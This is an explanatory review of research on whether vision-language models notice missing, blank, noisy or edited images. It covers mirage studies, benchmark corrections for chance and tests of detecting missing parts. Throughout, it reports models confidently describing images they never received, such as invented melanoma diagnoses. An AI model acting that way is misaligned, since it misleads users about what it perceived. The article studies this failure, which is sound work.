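# Do multimodal models know the limits of their own perception?

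## What would it mean for a model to know the limits of its perception?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to read invoices, describe photographs and ask about medical scans, but sometimes the image never reaches the model. Suppose a user photographs a mole on her arm and asks whether it looks dangerous, but the upload fails without an error and the model receives only her question. The model replies that the mole is dark brown with irregular borders, and that she should see a dermatologist about a possible melanoma.

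Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) warn of this case in *Mirage*. They use "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. When they asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a skin picture that did not exist, melanoma was among the most common diagnoses. A picture can also go missing partway through a longer chain of software, where no person is watching, and the invented description then passes to the next program.

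Did anything inside the model differ between the failed upload and a successful one? If so, why was it missing from the reply? Both answers depend on how a photograph gets into a language model.

### From photograph to tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, or small units of text, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. A photograph has to take the same form before the model can use it. In most published designs, software resizes the picture to fit a limit and cuts it into square patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns the patches into vectors that carry information about edges, textures and objects. A much smaller network, the projector, then converts those vectors into the format of the language model's own tokens. As Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Seeing without Looking*, the image tokens and the question's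 tokens form one sequence, from which the language model writes its answer one token at a time. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors are placed in the model's context like the embedding of any other token.

Models differ in how they pass images to the language model. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projector merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one token, and the model also feeds features from three encoder depths into the language model's first three layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder, in which one matrix multiplication maps raw patches into the language model. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision keeps images out of the token sequence and feeds them to the language model through separate layers. Outsiders can only guess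 at the design of some commercial systems, such as Gemini, whose architecture Google does not disclose (*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, 2026).

For missing and blank images, the most important fact is that the number of image tokens depends on the picture's size or on a fixed setting, not on what the picture shows. In Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, one token stands for a block of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for its recent models. The older open model LLaVA-1.5 pads and shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and always produces 576 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026).

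### What the model receives when something goes wrong

When the image is missing, the model receives only the user's text. Nothing in the input marks where the image should have been, and the input is the same whether the upload failed or the user forgot to attach the file. The only clue is that the text refers to an image but the input contains no image tokens.

A black frame is a very different input from an absent image. At 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, it produces the same 1,296 tokens as a photograph of that size, and every one of them encodes a patch of black. The model therefore has plenty of evidence both that it received an image and that the image shows nothing. Researchers often treat the two conditions as interchangeable, though a result about one need not hold for the other. For instance, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) develops its theory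 for an absent image but uses black images in its experiments.

de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, show how far the conditions can come apart. They asked models to choose driving actions from pictures of a simulated road, then swapped the road for a plain grey frame or sent no image at all. With the grey frame, the small model SmolVLM chose the same action as before on 90% of frames. With no image, it did so on only 10%. The first number is less striking than it looks, because SmolVLM gives nearly every picture the same action anyway, but taking the picture away did break the habit. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B drew the line elsewhere. It chose to stop on all 144 grey frames, on all 144 frames of random noise and on all 144 prompts without an image, so for its driving decisions an empty picture counted as no picture. Neither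 result shows that a model would tell anyone about the problem, since the task gave them only driving actions to choose from.

An image file too corrupted to open produces an error or a missing image. A file that opens but is noisy, smeared or heavily compressed produces the usual number of tokens, with unusual content. Anthropic warns that its Claude models may hallucinate on images that are low-quality, rotated or very small (under 200 pixels).

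Other pictures are intact but lack the detail needed to answer the question. Resizing removes detail, and the user never sees the loss. On its standard resolution tier, Anthropic shrinks a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 1,456 by 819. A mole 40 pixels wide in the original becomes about 15 pixels wide, roughly half the width of one patch. In LLaVA-1.5, it would shrink to three or four pixels. The model doesn't receive the file's metadata, which might have shown that the original was sharper.

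Some files come in a form that the system cannot process. OpenAI rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches after resizing, in which case the model never runs and the surrounding software has to tell the user. If the application ignores the error and sends the question anyway, the model receives the question without the image. Problems are harder to detect when the system silently converts a file. Anthropic's system keeps only the first frame of an animation, so a model asked how the clip ends receives an intact image of the first frame.

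### Where the invented lesion comes from

The model had no photograph, so its description of the mole had to come from a language prior, which is what a model expects from the text and its training alone. People rarely photograph a mole that doesn't worry them, and a model trained on what people post and publish will have learned that.

Ahmed and colleagues give two formal reasons why such expectations take over. The first is that using the image may reduce a model's training loss only slightly. The difference in loss between the best possible model that uses the image and the best possible model that ignores it equals the conditional mutual information *I(A; V | Q)*, which is the amount of information the image *V* gives about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. If 90% of the questions of some type have the answer "yes", a model that ignores the image and always assigns 90% probability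 to "yes" has an average loss of 0.47 bits per question. If yes and no were equally common, its loss would be a full bit. More predictable answers therefore leave less loss for the image to reduce, which weakens the training pressure to use it.

The other reason concerns what training leaves out. Ordinary training data, they argue, contain no absent or mismatched images, so the loss never favours one response to such an input over another. Suppose the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training makes likely for the question. Then

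*p(a | q, no image) ≈ p(a | q, v\*)*,

where *v\** is the single likeliest image. The model answers about the picture that usually comes with a question like this one. The averaging is an assumption and Ahmed and colleagues do not derive it, though it fits the skew towards alarming diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues found.

How well a model can answer from its prior alone depends on the questions. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues used, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. Lan and colleagues tested open models on three benchmarks and found that accuracy was close to chance without the image. A prior may also produce answers in more than one way. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model sometimes answers straight from the text and at other times builds an internal representation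 of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. They leave the causal test to later work.

### Registration, monitoring and reporting

A language prior explains what the model wrote about the mole, but not why the model gave no warning. To explain the missing warning, it helps to distinguish three things that "the model noticed" can mean.

- **Registration:** the state of the input leaves a distinguishable trace in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
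- **Monitoring:** the model treats that trace as information about its input and can use it to guide its answer.
- **Reporting:** the output tells the user that the input is missing, damaged or insufficient.

Here, a model "knows" that its input is bad if it registers the fault and monitors it. The word describes a function, as when we say a car's electronics know that the fuel is low, and implies nothing about consciousness.

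Each of the three can fail by itself. In a variant of the opening case, the photograph arrives, but compression has wiped out the mole's fine detail, so the encoder produces nearly the same vectors as it would for a mole with smooth edges. Registration has failed here because the model has no trace of the loss to work with, even though the same model might detect and report a black frame every time.

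In the earlier example of the failed upload, the sequence lacks hundreds of tokens, and anyone comparing the activations with those from a successful upload could tell them apart. If nothing in the model uses that difference to judge whether it can describe a mole, monitoring has failed. The model may still be able to write "no image came through", and may do so as soon as the user mentions that her connection dropped.

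Or suppose the application instructs the model to return only a diagnosis. The model returns "melanoma" when asked about the mole, but it correctly answers no when asked in a separate message whether a photograph is attached, so its failure is one of reporting.

A correct warning can be misleading too, because a model can report a limit on its perception without monitoring whether that limit applies. A model that opens every reply about skin with "I may not be able to see your image clearly" will give the right warning after a failed upload, but it will give the same warning after a successful one.

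Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, divide the process similarly. They replace a picture with a black frame of the same size and test whether the model registers the change, whether the change alters the probabilities of its next words, and whether the model then refuses or commits to an answer. The second stage is a weaker requirement than monitoring, since a different input can shift the probabilities without the model treating the difference as a fault.

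### Two explanations of the same silence

The reply about the melanoma has two possible explanations. In the first, missing monitoring, the model gives no warning because nothing in it tracks the state of its input in a usable way. In the second, suppressed reporting, the model tracks the problem, but instructions, training or habit keep the problem out of the answer. Clinicians face a similar ambiguity when they have to distinguish anosognosia, a patient's unawareness of their own neurological deficit, from denial.

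If a model can tell that an image is missing but doesn't report it, permission to say "there is no image" might be enough. If it can't tell, the same permission would make it warn more often without helping it warn on the right inputs, and the model would need new training or an outside check.

An experiment by Asadi and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish the accounts by behaviour alone. They gave GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without the images, either asking as if the image were there or saying that it was missing and asking for a best guess. Accuracy was lower when the model was told the image was missing. In one benchmark, it did better without the notice in 23 of 30 subject categories and worse in five. If the model had already been taking the missing image into account, the notice should arguably have made no difference, so the drop is weak evidence that monitoring is missing.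 But the instruction to guess may also have changed how much effort or caution went into the answer, and Asadi and colleagues call their own reading of the mechanism inferential.

Looking inside the model is the obvious next move, and the usual instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, some with a real photograph and some with a black frame, and records the activation vector *h* at a chosen layer each time. The probe gives every number in *h* a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

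*p(blank) = σ(w · h + b)*.

Here *w* contains the weights, *b* is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits *w* and *b* on some of the inputs and tests the predictions on the rest. If the probe predicts well on those held-out inputs and a control with shuffled labels predicts poorly, the activations carry the information.

A successful probe establishes only registration. The researcher's classifier reads the trace, but the model might not use it. Hong and Quan say that their probes do not test whether the signal influences the model's decision. When an image is missing, registration is almost guaranteed because the two sequences are so different. The trace can be perfectly clear even when monitoring is missing, so a successful probe alone is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

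### An absent picture and an insufficient one

Whether an image is present depends only on the input, but whether it is good enough also depends on the question. A blurred photograph of an arm can show whether a mole is near the wrist but not whether its border is irregular. A model could therefore detect every missing image and still be very bad at recognising when a real one doesn't support an answer. To do that, it has to work out what the question requires and compare that with the detail available.

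Lan and colleagues gave seven open models questions with an explicit "unknown" option. When they mixed heavy noise into the images, Gemma 3 12B chose "unknown" 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 81%. With no image at all, both chose it 0% of the time, although it was the right answer. Their caution therefore did not come from a general sense of lacking evidence, and it may have been little more than a response to the look of noise.

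A model's vision layers can also contain information about poor image quality that its answers don't reflect. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) used photographs that people had rated for quality to compare probes on the vision layers with the models' stated judgments. For the small Gemma 4 E2B, the probe's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.905, while the model's stated judgment correlated at 0.538. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 0.913 and 0.787. But on KADID, a collection of artificially distorted images, probes fitted to the ordinary photographs never clearly beat the Qwen models' answers. Even an accurate quality score also ignores the question being asked, so it would be the same whether a user wants to know where her mole is or whether its border is irregular.

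## How often do models answer about an image they were never given?

A missing image is the easiest fault to test for, because researchers don't have to judge whether an image is good enough for a particular question. They send the question without its image and count the replies that mention that something is missing. When Asadi and colleagues did this with the leading models of late 2025, most replies did not mention that anything was missing.

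A reply counts as a mirage only if it describes the absent image without expressing uncertainty or stating that the description rests on an assumption. The reply "I can't see a photo, but most moles are harmless" is therefore not a mirage.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details when responding to a real input. It might describe a second dog in a photograph of one dog, or invent a citation in an essay it was asked to write. In a mirage, the whole reply assumes an image that the model never received. The reply can still be correct. If a model reports clear lungs on an X-ray it was never given, and the patient's lungs happen to be clear, comparing the report with the patient will reveal no error, so one has to know what the model received to detect the mirage.

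### The Phantom-0 test

Phantom-0 is a set of 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and retinal photographs to licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. Asadi and colleagues sent each question as plain text, with no system prompt and no hint that a picture was missing. If it could be read as a general-knowledge question, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then classified each reply by whether it mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither.

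Averaged over the categories, the rate was above 60% for the frontier models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer versions sometimes had higher rates than the versions they replaced. With routine evaluation instructions, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

The replies were oddly precise. Gemini 3 Pro counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described branching fibres and central nuclei. When asked about a celestial object, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. The models should have agreed more often if they had been recalling a particular picture that goes with each question.

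The 60% figure depends on a judge that was given only the reply. The judge would count a refusal on medical grounds as a mirage if it never mentioned the image, but would not count a hedged description of an invented picture. The first error raises the measured rate and the second lowers it, and Asadi and colleagues report no comparison of the judge with human raters. Each category has ten questions, so one reply changes its rate by ten points, and the differences between categories mean little. A model's overall rate is more precise, with a standard error of about 3.5 points over 200 replies. These rates apply to models reached through a programming interface. In the companies' consumer apps, the models acknowledged missing images more often.

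### Diagnoses of scans that do not exist

The absent skin picture was one of five medical images that Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose. The others were an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They made each request 200 times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance element in a model's output. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Many of these diseases would call for urgent action, such as carcinoma and STEMI, a type of heart attack.

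Each request began with the line "number of image attachments: 1", meant to imitate the information that software adds when a user attaches a file, so the model was falsely told that an image was there. The test is good evidence of what Gemini 3 Pro invents when it accepts that statement, but poor evidence of how often it would fail to notice a missing image without the false line.

Whether the answers are biased depends on what they are compared with. Doctors usually send tissue to a pathologist because they suspect something, so naming a disease for most slides might roughly match how often slides show disease. But if someone's upload failed, the diagnosis would still not be based on their slide. Mirages can also be too reassuring. In response to a Phantom-0 question about abnormal findings on a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report that found nothing acute.

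### Benchmark scores without the images

Developers usually demonstrate visual ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues gave six of them to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks are medical (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three are general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). From the results they computed a mirage score:

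*mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images*.

The models averaged between 70% and 80%. Among the benchmarks the scores ran from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

This ratio is easy to over-read, because guessing earns marks too. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right without images and 80% with them. Its mirage score is 0.75. If every question has four options, though, blind guessing would get 25%, and the model's accuracy above chance has gone from 55 points to 35. The share it keeps is

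*(60 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) ≈ 0.64*.

The inflation is worse on yes-or-no questions, where a model that guesses at random without images and answers perfectly with them gets a mirage score of 0.5.

That undercuts one of the more striking claims in *Mirage*, that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added, which means every mirage score was above 0.5. The VQA-RAD questions in the test were all yes-or-no, so random guessing would nearly guarantee a score above 0.5 on that benchmark.

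Asadi and colleagues also published how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, so the correction for chance can be calculated. The correction assumes four options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
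| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
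| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Two of Gemini 3 Pro's scores are below 0.5, which contradicts the statement about every pairing. The counts may come from a separate run, but Asadi and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even after the correction, the models kept between a quarter and nearly two thirds of their above-chance accuracy without an image, which is a lot for tests of vision.

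### The text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how much the wording of a question can give away, using ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set. On a held-out test, the model scored higher than all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations, some of which could pass for the reference ones.

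The model practised on 100,000 questions from the same source but never saw an X-ray, so it had not learned to read them. A radiologist meeting the questions for the first time lacks that practice. The model is unlikely to have memorised the test answers, because the test was held out and the underlying model came out about nine months before ReXVQA. The remaining explanation is that it used regularities in how the questions and options are worded. Asadi and colleagues suspect that some such regularities enter benchmarks through the language models that help to write them.

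This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of vision, but it has no bearing on whether a vision-language model notices a missing image, because the small model had no image input.

### B-Clean and its dependence on the models compared

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to strip a benchmark of the questions that models can answer blind:

1. Every model in the comparison answers the whole benchmark without images.
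2. The researchers delete each question that at least one model got right.
3. As an option, they train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any available training set, then delete whatever that model gets right as well.
4. All the models answer the remaining questions with the images restored.

They ran it without the optional step on the three models and three benchmarks in the table. About a quarter of the questions in each benchmark remained: 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. Most scores fell. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro stayed at 68%.

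B-Clean's result depends on which models it uses, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a model can only remove more questions, and a model added later can't be compared fairly with the earlier ones. On MicroVQA, no single model answered more than 468 of the 1,042 questions correctly without the images, but B-Clean removed 802 when it used all three models.

Some of these deletions are just luck. If three models guessed independently on a benchmark with five options per question, at least one would be right on

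*1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%*

of the questions, and B-Clean would delete half of a benchmark whose text gave nothing away. With ten models it would delete 89%. Real models tend to make the same guesses, which reduces the loss, but the three quarters that B-Clean removed must still overstate how much could be answered from text.

The surviving questions are also an unusual sample, because every model got all of them wrong without the image. Where a model has a strong language prior about an answer, that prior is therefore misleading. GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing with five options, as one would expect if the model has the image but sometimes follows its prior anyway. A score on a cleaned benchmark is closer to a measure of whether a model can use the image to override a wrong prior than of its visual understanding in general.

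Asadi and colleagues stress that cleaning changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, but they finished about five questions apart on one benchmark and ten on the other, too few to establish an order. A more interesting result is that GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro disappeared.

### Answering from text is not the same as staying silent

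*Mirage* claims that models can answer many benchmark questions from the text alone, and that they often fail to tell the user that an image is missing. Either claim could be true without the other. A model that replied "No image came through, but going by the wording the answer is probably B" would raise its mirage score while being honest with the user. A model that invents a licence plate misleads the user without gaining anything on a benchmark.

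The benchmark experiments are relevant only to the first claim. For the multiple-choice tests, such as MicroVQA and MMMU-Pro, Asadi and colleagues instructed the models to select exactly one answer, and they kept this instruction when they removed the images. A model that detected the missing image could not decline to answer without breaking the instruction. The evidence for the second claim comes from Phantom-0, which did not restrict how the models could reply.

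B-Clean doesn't address the second claim either, because it deletes questions that a model answered correctly without the image and keeps those that it answered confidently but wrongly. Ben-Levi and colleagues encountered this problem when they needed examples of non-mirage behaviour to train probes. Labelling the examples by the B-Clean criterion made the probes much less accurate, so the team relied on replies that explicitly mentioned the missing image. Such replies were scarce, and one of their open models, GLM-4.6-flash, produced so few on three of four benchmarks that they dropped it from the main results.

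### Newer models

The best test of more recent models is in *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images, and removed or revised any that could be answered from the text. They then gave the final 1,116 questions to 28 models without the images. The models pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of the 31,248 replies.

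Models varied widely around that average. Grok 4.7, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each acknowledged the missing image about half the time, and together they account for 57% of all acknowledgements. The other 25 models averaged 4.4%. Claude Opus 5 never acknowledged it, although safety filters left some of the Claude models' replies empty, and these counted as no acknowledgement.

| Model | Acknowledged the missing image | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without | Mirage score |
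|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% | 37.0% | 12.8% | 0.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% | 0.37 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 44.2% | 24.5% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.57 |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 0.5% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.96 |

Comparing the 9.2% with the Phantom-0 rates doesn't show that things have got worse, because Han and colleagues used a stricter criterion, under which a guess with a warning attached counts as an answer. Their prompt also told the models to read the images carefully and return a final answer in a fixed format. The prompt can't fully explain the results, though, because all the models received the same instructions, yet some declined half the time while others almost never did. The age of the model can't fully explain them either. OpenAI's rate of declining rose from 13.1% with GPT-5.5 to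 48.0% with GPT-6 Astra, whereas Google's fell from 1.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.8% with Gemini 4 Argon.

The same data show that the mirage score is a poor measure of how often a model declines to answer. GPT-6 Astra has a low score largely because a withheld answer counts as wrong. On the questions it attempted, it was right about 38% of the time, somewhat more often than Gemini 4 Argon, though it may have attempted the easier ones. Intern-S1 Pro has a very high score because it gains so little from the images when it has them.

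Whether a model objects to a missing image can also depend on the question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning across several views of one scene, includes a run without images. Three open models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, refused none of the 1,300 questions. Gemma 4 31B refused all 300 questions about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 that asked for a count. Gemma can evidently refuse when images are missing, but something about counting questions usually keeps it from doing so.

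The "mirage rate" in *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) comes from a test that always supplied an image. A quarter of the images were the right ones, and the rest were black or unrelated. The reported rates for 14 models, between 57.3% and 75.0%, look close to the Phantom-0 results, but they measure how often a model accepted a bad image. They are percentages of all inputs, including those with the right image, so they could not have exceeded 75%. The models accepted between 76% and 100% of the bad images.

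### Missing video and missing sound

Models that accept video behave similarly. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on questions about everyday recordings. The recordings don't answer 631 of these questions, such as what the person filming will do next with the dog. They asked the models for a brief answer, first with the video and then without it. Without the video, the models declined between 0.2% (InternVideo2.5-8B) and 42.6% (a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B) of these 631 questions.

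GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were more willing to answer without the video than in the first condition, when they had it. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of the questions with the video and 5.2% without it, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 39.4% to 15.8%. Similarly, Lan and colleagues' models chose "unknown" for noisy pictures but never for absent ones. These models may become cautious only when they see a scene that doesn't show the answer. However, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B declined more often without the video.

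For sound, most of the evidence concerns benchmark scores. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed all the audio from three benchmarks and found that eight models kept, on average, between 60% and 72% of their accuracy. The wording of some questions gives away the answer, such as one that asks for the source of the "moo sound". After subtracting chance, the share of accuracy they kept falls to 45% on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro. Foo and colleagues also tested the language models from which the audio models were built. On MMAU, these averaged 37.4%, while the audio models averaged 44.6% without audio, so training on sound seems to have made the models better at answering without it.

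Other researchers have replaced the recording with silence, the audio equivalent of a blank image. Given 30 seconds of silence, the models in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) averaged 49.8% on a short version of MMAU, where guessing would score 25.5%. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) reports that additional training meant to improve audio models also raised their scores on silent clips, typically by about seven points on MMAU for the stronger methods. None of these studies counted how often a model mentioned that it could hear nothing.

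*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models would notice that videos of people falling over and things breaking had been muted. Five of the six described sounds that matched the pictures on more than 80% of the muted clips. The models expected sound because of what they saw, such as a skateboarder hitting concrete, and not because of how a question was worded. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about whether there was sound on all the original clips but on only 13.4% of the muted ones. Qwen3-Omni scored 95.1% and 0%, close to the 100% and 0% a model would get by reporting sound every time.

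## Do models notice when an image is damaged, altered or lacks the answer?

A poor image is a harder test than a missing one, because declining to answer isn't always right. Half a photograph may still show the dog that a user is asking about, and a model that refused every imperfect picture would be little use to people whose old phones take poor photos.

### Masked and noisy images

Lan and colleagues damaged pictures by painting half or three quarters of each one black, or by mixing it with random noise at a strength of 50% or 75%. Their most detailed results come from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to the same 300 questions in each condition. For 149 of them, the object was in the original photograph.

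In the "no image" condition, Lan and colleagues gave the models a black picture of fixed size because, according to their supplement, some models don't accept input without an image. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-32B never chose "unknown" in this condition. The study did not test how models respond when the image is missing.

| Picture | LLaVA-1.5-7B: "unknown" | LLaVA-1.5-7B: correct | Gemma 3 12B: "unknown" | Gemma 3 12B: correct | Gemma 3 12B: correct when it answered |
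|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 94% | 3% | 89% | 92% |
| Half black | 0% | 88% | 6% | 80% | 85% |
| Three quarters black | 0% | 78% | 9% | 74% | 82% |
| 50% noise | 0% | 91% | 36% | 51% | 80% |
| 75% noise | 0% | 74% | 78% | 13% | 60% |
| All black | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

LLaVA and the three Qwen3-VL models answered "no" to all 300 questions about whether an object was in the black frames. Those answers were correct, since a black frame contains no objects. The 50% score comes from marking them against the original photographs, about half of which didn't contain the object either. The answers don't show whether LLaVA detected that the frames were black or answered "no" by default. Gemma 3 was clearly wrong on 109 of the 300 black frames, where it said the object was present.

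Gemma's accuracy fell to 13% under heavy noise mostly because the scoring counts "unknown" as wrong. It chose "unknown" for 235 of the 300 questions, which was reasonable, since it got only 54% right under the same noise when "unknown" wasn't an option. It answered "yes" to the other 65 and was right on 39 of them, so it doesn't seem to have identified which pictures it could still make out.

Qwen3-VL-32B may have been able to tell which images it could still use. Under heavy noise, it answered only 57 of the 300 questions and got 45 of those 57 right (79%), compared with 60% when it had to answer every question. However, 57 answers is a small sample. LLaVA never chose "unknown" under heavy noise, although it gave 79 wrong answers. It had less reason for caution because it could still answer most of the questions.

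Lan and colleagues also asked the models to describe pictures freely, using a benchmark called AMBER. On black frames, 99.9% of Gemma 3's descriptions contained an invented object, while InternVL3 and Molmo scored zero on every measure, including how much of the original scene they described. Lan and colleagues caution that these extreme results probably reflect the habits of particular models or the way the scoring handles them, and they treat AMBER as supporting evidence only. A model could score zero on every measure by writing "the image is black", which would warn the user, or by writing nothing, which would not.

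### Pictures with an essential part removed

When Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object the models were asked about, the models still answered that it was there in 67% to 94% of the POPE pictures. That answer can be reasonable, because a black shape with the outline of a dog is good evidence of a dog. Lan and colleagues then used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated in 117 pictures. "No" was the only correct answer for these, but six models answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. The rest of the scene was apparently enough to suggest the object.

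*MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) made this harder by removing parts that an object almost always has, such as an aeroplane's engines. The researchers chose photographs by hand and edited most of them with Nano Banana 2, an image-editing model, and the rest with an eraser tool. People then checked every picture and discarded failed or unnatural edits, leaving 118 pictures. The researchers asked ten models to reason about each picture and then say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

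The models correctly answered that the part was visible in 93% to 98% of the unedited photographs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected that the part was missing in 75% of the edited ones.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether outside evidence would help. They gave the models a made-up result from an object detector, always showing that the detector had not found the part. In one setting the result came before the model's first answer, and in the other it came afterwards, with a request to answer again.

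| Model | "Clearly visible" (wrong) | "Not visible" (correct) | "Not visible", detector result before answering | "Not visible", detector result after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 75.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.1% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.2% | 58.5% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 58.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
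| GLM 4.6V | 46.6% | 52.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.3% | 49.2% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 29.7% | 48.3% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 51.7% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 44.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest if only "not visible" counts as correct, but it was also the least likely to call the part clearly visible. It answered "hard to see" for 40% of the pictures, which is wrong but still gives the user a reason to look again. A yes-or-no question would not have shown this difference.

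The detector result raised the average rate of correct answers from 56% to 66% when it came first and to 64% when it came afterwards. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are deeply convinced that the part is there. Discounting the detector result may be more reasonable than this conclusion suggests, because real detectors miss a lot. When the researchers ran a detector called OWLv2 at its default setting, it found the part in only 47% of the unedited photographs, so its failure to find a part is weak evidence that the part is missing.

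Tools for cropping the picture and adjusting its contrast hardly helped the three models tested with them. Gemini 3 Flash went from 70.3% to 75.2%, Qwen 3.5 Flash went from 47.5% to 51.7%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed at 48.3%. The larger gain amounts to about six of the 118 pictures. In one case, the model zoomed in on an aeroplane's tail and got a clear view of where the horizontal stabiliser should have been, but attributed its absence to the crop. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 either.

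These pictures do contain the answer, since a viewer can see that the engines are gone. The models answered wrongly because they relied on how aeroplanes usually look instead of what the pictures showed.

### Intact pictures that do not contain the answer

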